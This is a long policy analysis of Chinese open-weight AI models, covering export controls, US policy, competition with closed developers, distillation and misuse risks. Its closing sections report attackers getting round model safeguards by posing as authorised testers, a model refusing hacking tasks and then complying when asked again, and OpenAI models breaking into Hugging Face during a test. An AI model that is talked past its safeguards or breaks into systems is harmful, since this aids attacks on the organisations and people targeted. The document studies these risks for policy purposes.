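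A shortage of chips strengthens the case for publishing models. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) reports that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May that China had only 5% of America's computing power. As in Moonshot's case, outsiders can run a published model on their own computers, perhaps with American chips that the developer could not buy. Chinese chipmakers also benefit, because they can adapt their products to a model that many people already use. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) reports that eight Chinese chipmakers had DeepSeek's spring 2026 model running on its release day.

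American law does little to restrict these releases. A rule issued in January 2025 would have required licences to export the weights of advanced closed models, but it exempted published weights, and the government withdrew it two days before it was due to take effect. Two Chinese legal scholars cited by Cheung and Wang concluded that uploading a model to Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, makes its spread hard for American regulators to block.

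### How much of this is Chinese policy?

Chinese companies had commercial reasons to publish their models, even without government pressure. Li Zixuan, a product director at Zhipu, said that the company's main model was closed in 2024 and that its leaders changed their minds after DeepSeek released R1. He added that American customers would not accept a Chinese company's paid interface, so Zhipu had to release its models openly to enter that market.

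The Chinese government probably did not order companies to publish their models. ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, kept its Doubao models closed. According to Chinese press reports, Alibaba's engineers and managers disagreed in January 2026 because the engineers wanted to publish all the weights and the managers wanted to protect income from paid access.

The Chinese government has allowed the releases, praised them and used them in its diplomacy. Graham Webster points out in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that officials can stop any Chinese company from publishing weights, by legal or other means. So they must have judged the risks of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 acceptable. Official support for "open source and openness" goes back to a national AI plan of 2017, before modern language models existed. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* concluded that government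 support had played a substantial part in the success of Chinese open models, though it was not the only cause, and that this support was not guaranteed to last.

China's diplomatic use of open-weight models became clear in July 2026. President Xi Jinping opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai the day after Moonshot announced Kimi K3, and 29 countries became founding members of a new World AI Cooperation Organization based in the city. Xi promised to provide AI as an "international public good", according to Lim and Wen's *As US ups stakes on AI, can China win over the world* (2026). Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) argues that China's bid to lead AI governance would make little progress without models that people around the world already use. The timing doesn't prove that Moonshot and the government coordinated, because any company would like to launch a product at its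 country's biggest AI event.

It is harder to show that the government wants to weaken American control over access. The clearest statements come from people close to the government. Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to the state broadcaster, wrote that China wanted to explore "another order" through an open-source AI ecosystem, according to Lim and Wen. Chinese state media had been describing American technology controls as an "AI Iron Curtain". Zhang Huibin, a Chinese law professor, wrote that countries that receive open models will "naturally accept" the technical standards that come with them. Webster mentions that Chinese leaders may like the pressure that cheap Chinese models put on American companies' prices, but does not claim that they planned it.

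Cheung and Wang add a domestic reason. Chinese ministries, banks and the army can run an open-weight model offline on secret data, and no supplier can cut them off. But they could do the same with a private copy from a Chinese company, so this argument better explains why the government wants Chinese models to exist than why it lets companies release the weights publicly.

### Openness and control in the same speech

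Xi's speech also called for control. One of his four views on how AI should develop was to "encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing", and the next was to strengthen awareness of risk and keep AI secure and controllable. Webster sees a tension between the two. Chinese leaders have long insisted on development and security together, but he thinks they had not yet decided how to balance them for open models.

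Webster doubts that fear of dissidents will change Chinese officials' minds. People in China must identify themselves to get online, and the most capable models can need hardware worth millions of dollars, so a dissident group would struggle to run one unnoticed. He thinks officials would be more likely to act if open models made cyberattacks on Chinese interests much easier.

Some officials were already considering limits. Earlier in July, Reuters had reported that the commerce ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss curbing foreign access to their best models. *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026), an article from the Center for a New American Security, an American think tank, says the options included barring public release. Chinese scholars had proposed grading models by risk. In May, Chen Bing of Nankai University presented a scheme to a Supreme People's Court roundtable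 in which developers would only have to register basic open models, the most advanced would need a security assessment, and those that bear on national security would generally stay closed.

### The draft export controls of October 2026

On 16 October, China's commerce and science ministries published a draft that would add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the country's export control list. It would ban exports of 14 and require a licence to export the other 26. The 14 include models trained on the country's most sensitive data, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026).

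Rong Zhihui (2026), in the Chinese magazine *Nan Feng Chuang*, lists the thresholds for a restricted model. Meeting any one of them is enough:

- its training took at least 10²⁶ calculations;
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters;
- it ranks among the ten most capable in the world.

Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 are all over the limit. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has only 1.6 trillion parameters but qualifies through its ranking. The rules would treat such a model differently depending on how it leaves China. The table follows the commerce ministry's explanation, as reported in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* ("The commerce ministry explains the revised export catalogue") (Xie and Huang, 2026).

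| What a company does with a restricted model | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Publishes the weights | Licence needed, but more or less automatic |
| Shares technology that is already public | No control |
| Sells access through an app, website or paid interface | No control |
| Runs it on its own cloud abroad | Licence needed, but it can be automatic |
| Installs it on a foreign customer's machines | Ordinary licence needed |

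A company that wants foreigners to have copies of a restricted model would therefore find it easier to release the weights publicly than to sell them to one customer. The restrictions don't apply to K3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro or the published version of Qwen3.8-Max, which are already public, but they do apply to ERNIE 5.0, which is closed.

Rong traces part of the policy to Manus, an AI agent that a Chinese team developed before moving its headquarters to Singapore. Meta agreed in December 2025 to buy the company for $2–2.5 billion. The Chinese government prohibited the purchase in April 2026, and Manus gave up the deal in August. The case helps explain why officials would restrict sales while easing publication. A buyer like Meta could have kept Manus's technology to itself, but it can't get exclusive control of a model that everyone can download.

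The ministry said that the controls were mainly for safety, that it wanted to encourage open source, and that the rules were not aimed at any country. It took comments until 15 November, according to China Money Network's *China Proposes New Export Controls on AI Technology Amid US Trade Truce* (2026). In the meantime, companies have to register before exporting any technology on the draft list.

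Analysts disagreed about what the draft meant for open models. In October, Vivek Chilukuri of CNAS wrote in *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* that it signalled a potential shift away from China's long-standing support for open weights. In *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (The Straits Times, 2026), Catherine Thorbecke argued that the government was making clear that it could stop the flow of models but was not doing so.

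The draft supports Thorbecke's view. It makes licences nearly automatic, which officials would not have done if they wanted to end open releases. But companies that need no permission today would have to ask for it, and the ministry could later refuse without a new law. This fits Webster's account of a government that is undecided and wants to keep its options open.

### The United States pulls in two directions

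American officials had also decided that open models were worth having. The government's 2025 AI Action Plan includes a section on encouraging them, according to the Chinese researcher Sun Zhanqing (2026) in *IPP Review*. The plan argues that the world's businesses and universities might adopt open models as their standard, so the United States needs leading ones based on American values. Chinese models were by then spreading fast. Sun cites Stanford research showing that they made up 17.1% of downloads on Hugging Face in the year to August 2025, against 15.8% for American models. By September about 63% of newly posted adaptations were built on Chinese models. Downloads are a poor measure of commercial use, since one company may download a model a hundred times while another serves a million customers from a single copy.

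Sun describes the resulting American strategy as two tracks. Closed models keep the lead in ability and earn the money, while open models compete to attract developers and set standards. The tracks can conflict. When the government restricted Anthropic's models in June, it gave foreign customers a reason to want weights they could keep, and the strongest open-weight models were Chinese.

Kimi K3 made the disagreement public. In July, some American officials were reportedly considering a ban on American companies using Chinese open-weight models. On 24 July, 32 companies and organisations published a letter urging policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models", according to Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026). Willison (2026) reports in *Open letters about AI development* that Microsoft organised the letter and that it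 had 235 signatories by early August.

Microsoft's jointly signed *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) argues that open weights increase competition, give customers control of their data and help defenders find security flaws. It concedes that nobody can recall weights after release, but opposes a ban. It also asks for more computing power for start-ups and researchers, and defends distillation as a normal technique. The text never mentions China and could be read as a plea for American open models only, but the ban being proposed at the time was on Chinese models.

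Most of the signatories stood to gain from cheap models. Nvidia, AMD and Intel sell chips, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google rent out computers. Smaller firms such as Together AI and Fireworks AI specialise in running open models for others. Replit and Notion build products on models, so they are customers for models as Merck was for gene data.

OpenAI's motives are harder to judge, because it earns its money from closed models. It was not among the first companies to sign, and Fortune's *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (2026) questioned the companies' sincerity. The editors of Sun's essay cite a New York Times report that OpenAI and Anthropic were lobbying regulators in the same weeks for closer scrutiny, citing security and intellectual property. A company can consistently want open models to be legal and dangerous ones to face checks, but OpenAI could also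 sign with little to lose once so many of its customers and suppliers had.

Anthropic did not sign the letter. It responded in a statement that it had never advocated a ban and that open models without dangerous capabilities were a public good. Some people had accused it of wanting a ban to protect its business.

The White House's AI framework, published in August, left out open models. One consultant told Axios that the framework was a poor tool for dealing with Chinese companies because it relies on voluntary cooperation from developers (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026). In September, Sharma reported that the administration was considering trade restrictions on Moonshot and an order making American companies liable for hosting Chinese models. By 21 October, China's commerce ministry was publicly objecting to American sanctions on Chinese AI companies (Xinhua, *China firmly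 opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies*, 2026).

Sharma doubts that a true ban on downloading would be lawful, and notes that every restriction Congress has passed, such as an order to remove DeepSeek's models from Pentagon systems, applies to the government's own purchasing. Even a lawful ban would do little to stop the bank in the earlier example, which is outside the United States, from downloading the Chinese model and using it to resist American conditions.

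### What a copy gives other countries

A downloaded model protects a country that makes neither leading chips nor leading models in the same way it protects a business, because nobody can switch it off. Many governments developing their own AI are hedging against the risk that Washington will restrict access or use their dependence as leverage, according to CNAS (2026). Singapore's national AI programme built a recent model on Qwen, and Southeast Asia's main regional projects have deliberately used both American and Chinese models as starting points.

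But a copy is useful only to someone who can run it. At one byte per parameter, K3 takes up 2.8 terabytes of memory. Countries that adopt such a model must buy or rent the machines to run it, often from American or Chinese companies. In 2025 Malaysia announced what it called sovereign AI, a DeepSeek model running on Huawei chips, and withdrew the announcement within a day under American pressure. DeepSeek could not have taken the model back, but American officials still had influence over the rest of the system.

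A government that has a copy of a model also does not automatically get the next version. Sharma considers this the main source of dependence, and compares it to dependence on telecommunications equipment. In 2006 the Chinese company ZTE offered Ethiopia $1.5 billion in state-backed credit to build a national network. Mobile subscriptions grew more than tenfold in five years, but Ethiopia lost so much bargaining power that it later split the follow-on work between ZTE and Huawei to regain some. Such equipment is also expensive to remove. The US Congress set aside $1.9 billion to replace Chinese gear in rural networks, and approved costs rose to $4.98 billion.

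The comparison is more a warning about what could happen than a description of what has happened. Sharma herself says that engineers can move a Chinese model to American chips in days, and that a ministry that can switch to an American model next quarter is not yet dependent. Dependence would grow if a country trained its engineers, wrote its software and adapted its models around one Chinese model family until switching became expensive. Using both American and Chinese models protects against this only while both countries keep publishing good ones.

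The American government has promoted a different arrangement, opening a programme in April 2026 to help companies export complete packages of AI technology. CNAS's *American AI Exports Need a Sovereignty Solution* (2026) argues that the programme's success may depend on meeting other countries' demand for control. Sharma thinks Nvidia comes closest to a competing offer, because it wants to sell chips and will help governments build their own systems, though those governments would then depend on Nvidia.

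### How far the genome comparison goes

The governments and charities behind the Human Genome Project also published the genome sequence while a competitor was trying to sell access to it. Clinton and Blair supported both free access to the raw data and patents on gene-based inventions. China's draft similarly separates what companies publish from what they sell privately.

The genome funders required grantees to release their data, while the Chinese government mostly lets companies decide whether to publish models they built for their own reasons. China and the United States also each want the world to build on their models, whereas it made no difference to scientists whether a British or an American laboratory had sequenced a gene.

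The public genome also replaced what Celera was selling, whereas an open-weight model is only an alternative to a closed one and may be worse. A scientist could read the public sequence on an ordinary computer, but running K3 takes a roomful of expensive machines.

Human DNA also barely changes, so the public project could finish its work. Even if its funders had closed the databases to new data in 2005, scientists would have had nearly the whole genome. But if the Chinese government ended open releases, other countries would keep the models already released, which would fall further behind newer ones every few months.

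## Do free models take away closed developers' advantage?

A free model harms a closed developer only if it weakens whatever keeps that developer's product exclusive. That was sometimes a patent in genetics, but in AI it is mostly secrecy and a technical lead.

### Weights and patents

Published weights are weak prior art because they don't show how the developer made the model. Nobody can tell from Kimi K3's weights how Moonshot chose its data or trained the model. If Moonshot had found a way to train models with half the usual number of chips and released the weights without explaining the method, a closed developer that found the same method a year later could probably still patent it.

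Releasing a model discloses its structure, which users need to run it, so a release can block a later patent on the same structure. The technical papers that many developers publish with their models can block patents on much more. DeepSeek's paper on R1 explains how the company trained the model by rewarding answers that a program could check. Nobody can now patent that method as described, though somebody could patent a non-obvious improvement to it.

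Closed developers may not need patents, because they can keep their training methods secret. A rival's release can make the lead those secrets protect less valuable, but it doesn't expose the secrets.

### How long is the lead?

Researchers usually measure the lead by how long ago a closed model first matched the best open-weight model's test scores. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, estimates the lead in cyber skills. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into a general index and lists its findings, including a separate one on cyber skills, in *Open-weight models*. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro. The newest review, Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), uses an index from the testing company Artificial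 Analysis.

| Source | Published | What the tests cover | How far open models trailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General ability | 4 months on average since January |
| CAISI | May 2026 | Five fields, including cyber | About 8 months (DeepSeek V4 Pro) |
| AISI | July 2026 | Cyber skills | 4–7 months (GLM-5.2) |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Cyber skills | 6–7 months (GLM-5.3) |
| Raschka | December 2026 | General ability | 3 months (Kimi K3.1 Pro); 6 months (Amazon Ergo, the best American one) |

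AISI's range comes from two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting flaws in software, GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months earlier. In the longer tests, a model had to break into a simulated company network on its own. On one of these, which has 32 steps and would take an expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released nearly seven months earlier. AISI considers the longer tests weaker evidence because it has fewer of them.

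A model that is only months behind can still be much less capable. In July, UK AISI / CAISI (2026) jointly found that Kimi K3 performed "significantly below" the newest closed models on cyber tests. The Decoder reports that neither K3 nor GLM-5.2 produced a full exploit (an attack that gives complete control), while the leading American models did so in 20 of 41 tasks.

CAISI's estimate is probably longer because of the tests it chose. On the tests DeepSeek chose to report, V4 Pro matched closed models about two months old. On CAISI's nine tests, two of which were not public, it matched GPT-5, which was eight months old. CAISI committed to its tests before seeing any results, so it could not have picked them to make a Chinese model look bad. *How far behind are open models?* found a similar difference across 17 tests, with a gap of 4–6 months on public tests and 8–10 months on private ones.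 Developers can train a model on problems that resemble a public test, which raises its score more than its usefulness.

CAISI also scored the models on a scale where every 200 extra points triple a model's odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 Pro scored 800. If GPT-5.5 solves a task 80% of the time, V4 Pro should solve it about 24% of the time.

Raschka's figure depends on the day of measurement, because an open model falls further behind every day until a better one replaces it. K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on 4 November and 93 days behind on 3 December. The figure also leaves out models that companies have not released. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, an analysis from the research firm SemiAnalysis, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) report that OpenAI finished training GPT-4 218 days before releasing it. Open developers also have unreleased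 models, so simply adding such a delay to the public gap would not give the true gap.

Closed developers' lead has not shrunk steadily. Epoch AI put it at about three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026, and Raschka's estimate for December is also three. Cloutier and colleagues nevertheless conclude that open models are catching up faster. Open models took 8.5 months to match o1-preview, the OpenAI model that began a new generation in 2024, but only 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5, which began the next one in late 2025. Both findings can be true, because closed developers have sped up too. OpenAI and Anthropic now release a model every 51 days on average, compared with every 120 days in the previous generation, so by the time an open model matches one closed model, another has replaced it.

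### What a free model does to prices

Suppose a business would get work worth 100 a month from the best closed model, and work worth 85 from the best open one, which costs 10 a month to run. The open model would leave the business 75 better off, so it will pay at most 25 for the closed one. If the closed developer releases a new model worth 120, it can charge up to 45. If an open model worth 115 then appears with the same running cost, the limit falls to 15. The closed developer can raise this limit only by improving its product.

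Measured price gaps vary widely, partly because researchers choose different closed models for comparison. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* cites two 2025 papers that found open models selling for 70–90% less than closed models of equal ability. In AISI's tests, on tasks that both models always solved, Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $0.28. CAISI compared V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, a small, cheap closed model of similar ability, and found that V4 Pro cost less on five of seven tests, with results ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. Closed developers can thus respond to free models by selling cheap models of their own.

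Free models do not always stay cheap to use. According to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), DeepSeek raised the price of its models' output by 2.3 to 4.6 times on 16 August 2026. AISI made its comparison before this increase.

### Who uses them

Open models have grown fastest on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can switch between hundreds of models. In July 2026 Chinese open-weight models held the top five places there, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency*. RedMonk cites a report that their share of business use on the site rose from 4.5% in early 2025 to 63% in summer 2026.

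These figures measure tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write, not spending. If the Chinese models cost a fifth as much per token as the others, 63% of the tokens would account for about 25% of the spending. OpenRouter also attracts developers who like to compare models, and its figures exclude direct use of ChatGPT and Claude.

A survey of developers in Mozilla's report found that 79% used open models, 71% used closed ones and half used both. But developers put open models into finished products less often than closed ones, by 12 percentage points. Only 17% said open models performed too poorly, while 27% complained about the cost of computers and 26% about security, privacy or legal compliance. Mozilla promotes open software, so it had little reason to exaggerate these difficulties.

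### How investors reacted

On 27 January 2025, a week after DeepSeek released R1, the chipmaker Nvidia lost a record $589 billion in market value. According to Epoch AI, R1 performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 at a thirtieth of the cost. Investors seem to have feared that companies would need fewer chips. But cheaper models can also increase demand for chips, as later happened when Nvidia itself paid for free ones. Nvidia's shares recovered, and Cloutier and colleagues claim that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work. The fall is therefore weak evidence about closed developers' profits, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had publicly traded shares.

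*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* looked for a more general pattern in bond yields, the annual returns investors get for lending money. In theory, long-term bond yields rise when people expect great abundance or human extinction, because both make saving less worthwhile. An earlier study found that yields fell around the release of new AI models, but nearly all the models it covered were closed.

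The new study covered 47 releases from late 2022 to 2025, 23 of them open and 24 closed. It followed yields on US government bonds from 15 trading days before each release to 15 after. Many of these periods overlapped, so the study estimated the effects of open and closed releases together to avoid counting the same market movement twice.

| | Closed releases | Open releases |
|---|---|---|
| Change in 30-year yields, in percentage points | −0.13 to −0.18 | +0.11 to +0.15 |
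| Probability of a change this large by chance | 1% or less | 4–8% |

The difference between the two columns was more certain than the rise around open releases, since in some checks the rise was indistinguishable from the ordinary trend. Neither a model's quality nor its distance from the best models explained the pattern, and among open models, neither did whether the model was Chinese.

The results suggest that investors expect open and closed models to affect the economy differently, but they are not evidence that free models hurt closed developers. One possible explanation is that open models push up yields by leading many more companies to borrow and invest in AI. The method assumes that companies do not time releases around other events that move markets. Share prices would be more direct evidence, but those results were inconclusive. In 2023–24 the shares of Nvidia, Meta, Microsoft,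 Google and Amazon did worse around open releases than around closed ones. Over the full period, Google and Amazon shares did slightly better around open releases, and many of the differences could easily have been due to chance.

### Why closed developers kept growing

OpenAI and Anthropic grew rapidly while open models were spreading. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd estimated that their combined annualized revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) reached $100 billion by July 2026, more than the $90 billion forecasters had expected by the end of the year. Cloutier and colleagues put Anthropic's alone at more than $65 billion in August.

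Free models may still have cost closed developers a good deal. The market grew so fast that a company could lose share and still multiply its sales, and without free competitors it might have charged more. Growing revenue also doesn't guarantee profit. RedMonk argues that to justify valuations of nearly $1 trillion each, the two companies would have to keep growing while charging prices that no longer subsidise use.

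Closed developers kept their customers partly because they continued to release models that could do things no open model could. Interconnects, a newsletter that covers open models, calls the result "perpetual catch-up" for open developers. An investor told Axios that open models might eventually handle 95% of companies' requests and leave OpenAI and Anthropic the other 5%. That 5% could still be a good business. If 95 routine requests earn one cent each and five difficult ones earn 50 cents each, the difficult ones bring in 72% of the money. But the share of work that needs the newest model may shrink. RedMonk argues that open models have already reached the level at which AI became widely useful in November 2025, and that for many tasks the improvements since then are unimportant.

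Customers also pay for more than a model. Cloutier and colleagues found that Kimi K3 scored higher than Claude Fable 5 on their own tests, yet they still preferred Fable for daily work because they considered tests an imperfect guide to real work and thought Anthropic had built better tools around its model, such as the coding assistant Claude Code. Closed developers also offer ready-made privacy and security arrangements, which a company running an open model may have to set up itself.

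Secrecy also helps a closed developer because it can use the methods its open rivals publish while hiding its own, the same advantage that Eisenberg saw in genomics. It may also learn more from its customers. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed laboratories could pull ahead by training models directly on users' feedback, which a developer cannot easily collect from users who run copies on their own machines.

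### Distillation

Open developers can also learn from closed ones through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. Those answers can be cheap to collect. One million answers of 2,000 tokens each would cost $9,000 at the price CAISI lists for GPT-5.4 mini's output, or $90,000 from a model ten times as expensive. The closed developer may have spent hundreds of millions of dollars learning to produce such answers.

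Developers often distil their own models, as Google did when it made its open Gemma models from its closed Gemini models. But a company that distils a rival's model and publishes the result gives away some of the rival's work as well as its own, whereas Merck paid for all the gene sequences it released.

Closed developers have limited legal protection against distillation, which means training a new model on the outputs of theirs. RedMonk notes that courts have not settled whether copyright covers model weights, so closed developers usually object that distillation breaks their terms of service. Those terms bind the customer who agreed to them but probably not a stranger who downloads the distilled model. Copyright protects Linux even against strangers, but a closed AI developer may have no such claim against people who use a distilled copy.

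American officials and companies increasingly accused Chinese developers of distillation in 2026. RedMonk, which called the accusations "unsubstantiated" in September, connects them to the ban on Chinese models that the US Treasury secretary and the White House science adviser suggested in July. The industry letter that Microsoft organised defended distillation in general but did not address whether anyone had broken a rival's terms.

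Experts disagreed about how much of these models' performance distillation explains. A headline in The Decoder suggested that distillation might account for K3's weakness in hacking. That is plausible, because closed models often refuse to answer questions about attacks, so a model trained on their answers would learn less about them. But Moonshot may also have trained K3 less on such tasks. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* argued that the success of Z.ai's model was "really not a distillation story". GLM-5.3 beat K3 on many tests with about a quarter as many parameters.

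Distillation works, and many closed developers forbid it, but the public evidence does not show how much it contributed to any Chinese model. Closed developers hold the records of who asked their models what, and open developers hold the records of what they trained on. Mozilla examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included a full account of how its training data was put together.

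Distillation would not eliminate a closed developer's lead even if it were common. A company can only distil a model it can use, so it has to wait for its rival to release one. Distillation can help the company catch up faster, but it would need its own research to get ahead. Closed developers can also delay releases or limit access to their strongest models, although that costs them sales.

### Are free models a form of dumping?

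Some critics accuse China of dumping AI models. In trade law, dumping means exporting a product for less than it sells for at home or less than it costs to make. RedMonk replies that the term fits open-weight models no better than it fits open source software. The weights are free in China too, and an extra copy costs almost nothing to make, though a price of zero doesn't cover the cost of training.

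*Flooding the AI Frontier*, by bturtel, the founder of an AI start-up, compares free models with China's subsidised factories, which sold cheaply abroad and came to dominate industries such as solar panels and electric cars. It argues that free models make it harder for American companies to charge enough to recover their research costs. If those companies then cut back, American engineers would lose the skills to build models from scratch, as American factories lost theirs. Chinese developers could continue because they depend less on making a profit. RedMonk reports that China has an $8 billion national fund for AI, which helps to support Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai.

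bturtel doubted that the strategy would work as well in AI. A business can often replace one model with another by changing a single line of code, so it does not become dependent on a Chinese supplier. American companies also host Chinese models and keep the revenue. And several of China's American competitors, such as Google and Meta, can pay for AI research from other income.

In Easterbrook's account of predatory pricing in the Wallace case, a company drives out its competitors and then raises its prices. OpenAI and Anthropic have not left, and their sales have grown faster than forecasters expected. DeepSeek raised its prices in August, but anyone can host the models it has already published, so customers can go elsewhere if it charges much more than the cost of running them. It could earn monopoly profits only if its competitors left and it then stopped publishing new models.

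However, if the Chinese government mainly wants to weaken the American AI industry, it could consider the subsidies worthwhile even if no Chinese company ever raised its prices to recover the money. That strategy would be working if American companies invested less in building models, but their spending so far gives little sign of that. Open-weight start-ups such as DeepSeek and Moonshot may be the first to need rescuing, since RedMonk considers their finances even less certain than those of their closed competitors.

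## What risks come with releasing a model to weaken a rival?

Merck could not take back the gene sequences it published, so other companies could build on them without worrying that it would change its mind. Published model weights cannot be taken back either, but a model can also do harmful work for whoever runs it. Somebody who wanted to misuse a gene sequence would still have needed a laboratory and years of training. Criminals use Linux, but they could do much the same on Windows. A model that can write attack software provides some of the skill an attacker would otherwise need. The genome and software cases are therefore useful for understanding motives and competition, but they are poor evidence of how dangerous it is to release a model.

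Some risks come with any release of model weights, whatever the motive. A company that releases a model to weaken a rival may increase those risks by publishing sooner, testing less, or leaving the leading company less time to be careful.

### Copies that nobody can recall

A closed developer can watch for misuse, ban users, strengthen its safeguards when people get around them, and withdraw the model. AISI points out that a developer permanently gives up these options when it publishes the weights. It can still train the model to refuse harmful requests, but users who have the weights can often undo that training. AISI's testers had little need to do so with DeepSeek V4 Pro, which refused a few hacking tasks but did them when asked again. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks either, according to UK AISI and CAISI.

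Developers also cannot repair published models centrally. If outsiders find a way to trick a closed model into revealing private files, its developer can fix the version that everyone uses. The developer of an open model can publish a corrected version, but a hospital running the old one stays exposed until its staff replace it, and models that other people built from the old weights may keep the flaw. Linux's developers have a similar problem, but nearly all their users want the repair, whereas somebody who uses a model to break into computers wants to keep the version with the weakest safeguards. Even the industry letter defending open weights conceded that modified versions are difficult to trace or reverse, according to Xinhua.

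The risk depends on what the model can do. In AISI's simulated attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, but it completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. If that 10% success rate held, five attempts would have a 41% chance of at least one success. Five attempts would also be cheap, since AISI estimates that a full-length run with GLM-5.2 costs about $46. The simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a real attacker might not get five attempts. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended systems on its own if somebody first gave it access to the network.

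### What attackers have used

*AI Hacking Incidents* (2026) collects published reports of cyberattacks in which the attackers used AI or probably did.

| | Reported attacks | Attacks in which AI did some of the attack work |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 27 | 0 |
| 2025 | 80 | 13 |
| 2026, to 17 November | 177 | 79 |

Some of the increase may be due to more people looking for attacks. Only 57 of the project's 289 entries since 2023 come from two or more independent publishers. Reports for only 119 of the entries include the model's name, so the list is not enough to determine what share of the attacks relied on open weights.

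Many of the best-documented cases of AI misuse involve closed models. Anthropic analysed 832 of the accounts it banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. One of its later reports describes a Russian-aligned spying campaign against more than 20 organisations (Otto, 2026, *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds*). In *Keep going, bro. You've got this!*, Biasini (2026) studied logs from attackers' own machines and found them using cloud tools such as Claude Code and Gemini.

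Other attackers combine open and closed models. The security company CrowdStrike found four hacking groups that had mostly used Claude, along with DeepSeek's open models, between May and August 2026. One of them broke into at least 15 organisations while targeting health care in Argentina. The groups often got round the safeguards by claiming to be doing authorised security tests, according to Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says Four Hacking Groups Used Claude and DeepSeek Models* (2026), which summarises WIRED's reporting. OECD's *Chinese Hackers Double Cyberattacks Using DeepSeek AI* (2026), an entry in an incident database, cites researchers who found that Chinese hackers had more than doubled their attacks with DeepSeek's help. It also mentions Claude Code and ChatGPT, so it is unclear how much of the increase depended on an open model.

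### What an open model adds

The risk an open model adds depends on what the same attackers could have done with only closed models. Suppose 100 groups want a model's help with an attack, closed developers' safeguards stop 10 of them, and an open model is good enough for 8 of those 10. The open model then makes 8 more attacks possible. If closed developers' safeguards improve enough to stop 50 groups, and the open model is still good enough for 80% of them, it makes 40 more attacks possible. Open weights therefore account for more of the risk as closed developers' safeguards improve.

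At least one attacker seems to have switched models after being refused. Enterprise DNA describes a report by the security researchers at Unit 42 about an attacker who turned to DeepSeek's model, which did not refuse, after Claude and OpenAI's models refused to run an automated attack. If the attacker was using DeepSeek's own paid service, however, DeepSeek could still have closed the account, and the case would be evidence of weak safeguards rather than of the danger of published weights.

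The public record probably understates the role of open models in attacks. A closed developer can log what its customers ask and report on it, but nobody outside an attacker's group sees what it does with a private copy of a model. CrowdStrike could tell which models its four groups used only because they had left their systems exposed on the web, which more careful groups would not have done. The evidence supports the modest conclusion that attackers have done serious harm with closed models and that open models have given some of them additional help, though nobody has a good estimate of how much.

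### Do defenders need the same tools?

Supporters of open weights reply that security teams need capable models too. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken into Hugging Face during an internal test. Timewell explains that Hugging Face contained the attack in conventional ways, such as replacing passwords and rebuilding the affected machines, and used the Chinese model GLM-5.2 to analyse what had happened. Udinmwen (2026), in *Chinese GLM-5.2 steals the spotlight after Hugging Face breach*, exaggerated in presenting the aftermath as an unexpected victory for Chinese AI. Hugging Face had tried commercial models first, apparently without success because of their safety measures, but said that this was no argument against such measures.

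The episode still shows why a defender might want a model that no supplier can restrict. The think tank ORF Middle East notes that only a few hundred approved organisations can use the most cyber-capable American models. A small hospital in Argentina is unlikely to be among them, and ORF adds that nobody choosing the organisations can know who will be attacked next.

Equal access to a model can help attackers more than defenders. If the model finds a flaw in a widely used program, an attacker can exploit it that day, while defenders have to write a fix, test it and install it on every machine. Defenders therefore gain most if they get the model first, which supports giving them early access more than it supports releasing the model to everyone at once.

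Open weights also let outsiders inspect a model, and AISI says that some safety research, including some of its own, requires them. Much of the testing can be done without them, and the British and American institutes tested K3 before Moonshot published its weights. A developer could also give researchers private copies, but it could then choose researchers who were unlikely to embarrass it.

### Why the motive matters

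A published model is equally dangerous whatever its developer's motive, but the motive can affect when the developer publishes and how much it tests first. A developer trying to weaken a closed rival has a reason to hurry, because a free model limits what the rival can charge only until the rival releases something better. Suppose a laggard's free model would cost the leader 20 million a month, and the leader will launch its next model in three months. Publishing today would cost the leader 60 million, while publishing after two months of safety tests would cost it 20 million. A company that publishes to attract researchers, or to reach customers it lacks the computers to serve, would lose much less by waiting.

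A lagging company also hurts the leader most by releasing a model that nearly matches the leader's best, and that is usually the most dangerous model the company has. A company that only wanted to be generous could release an older, usually less dangerous model instead.

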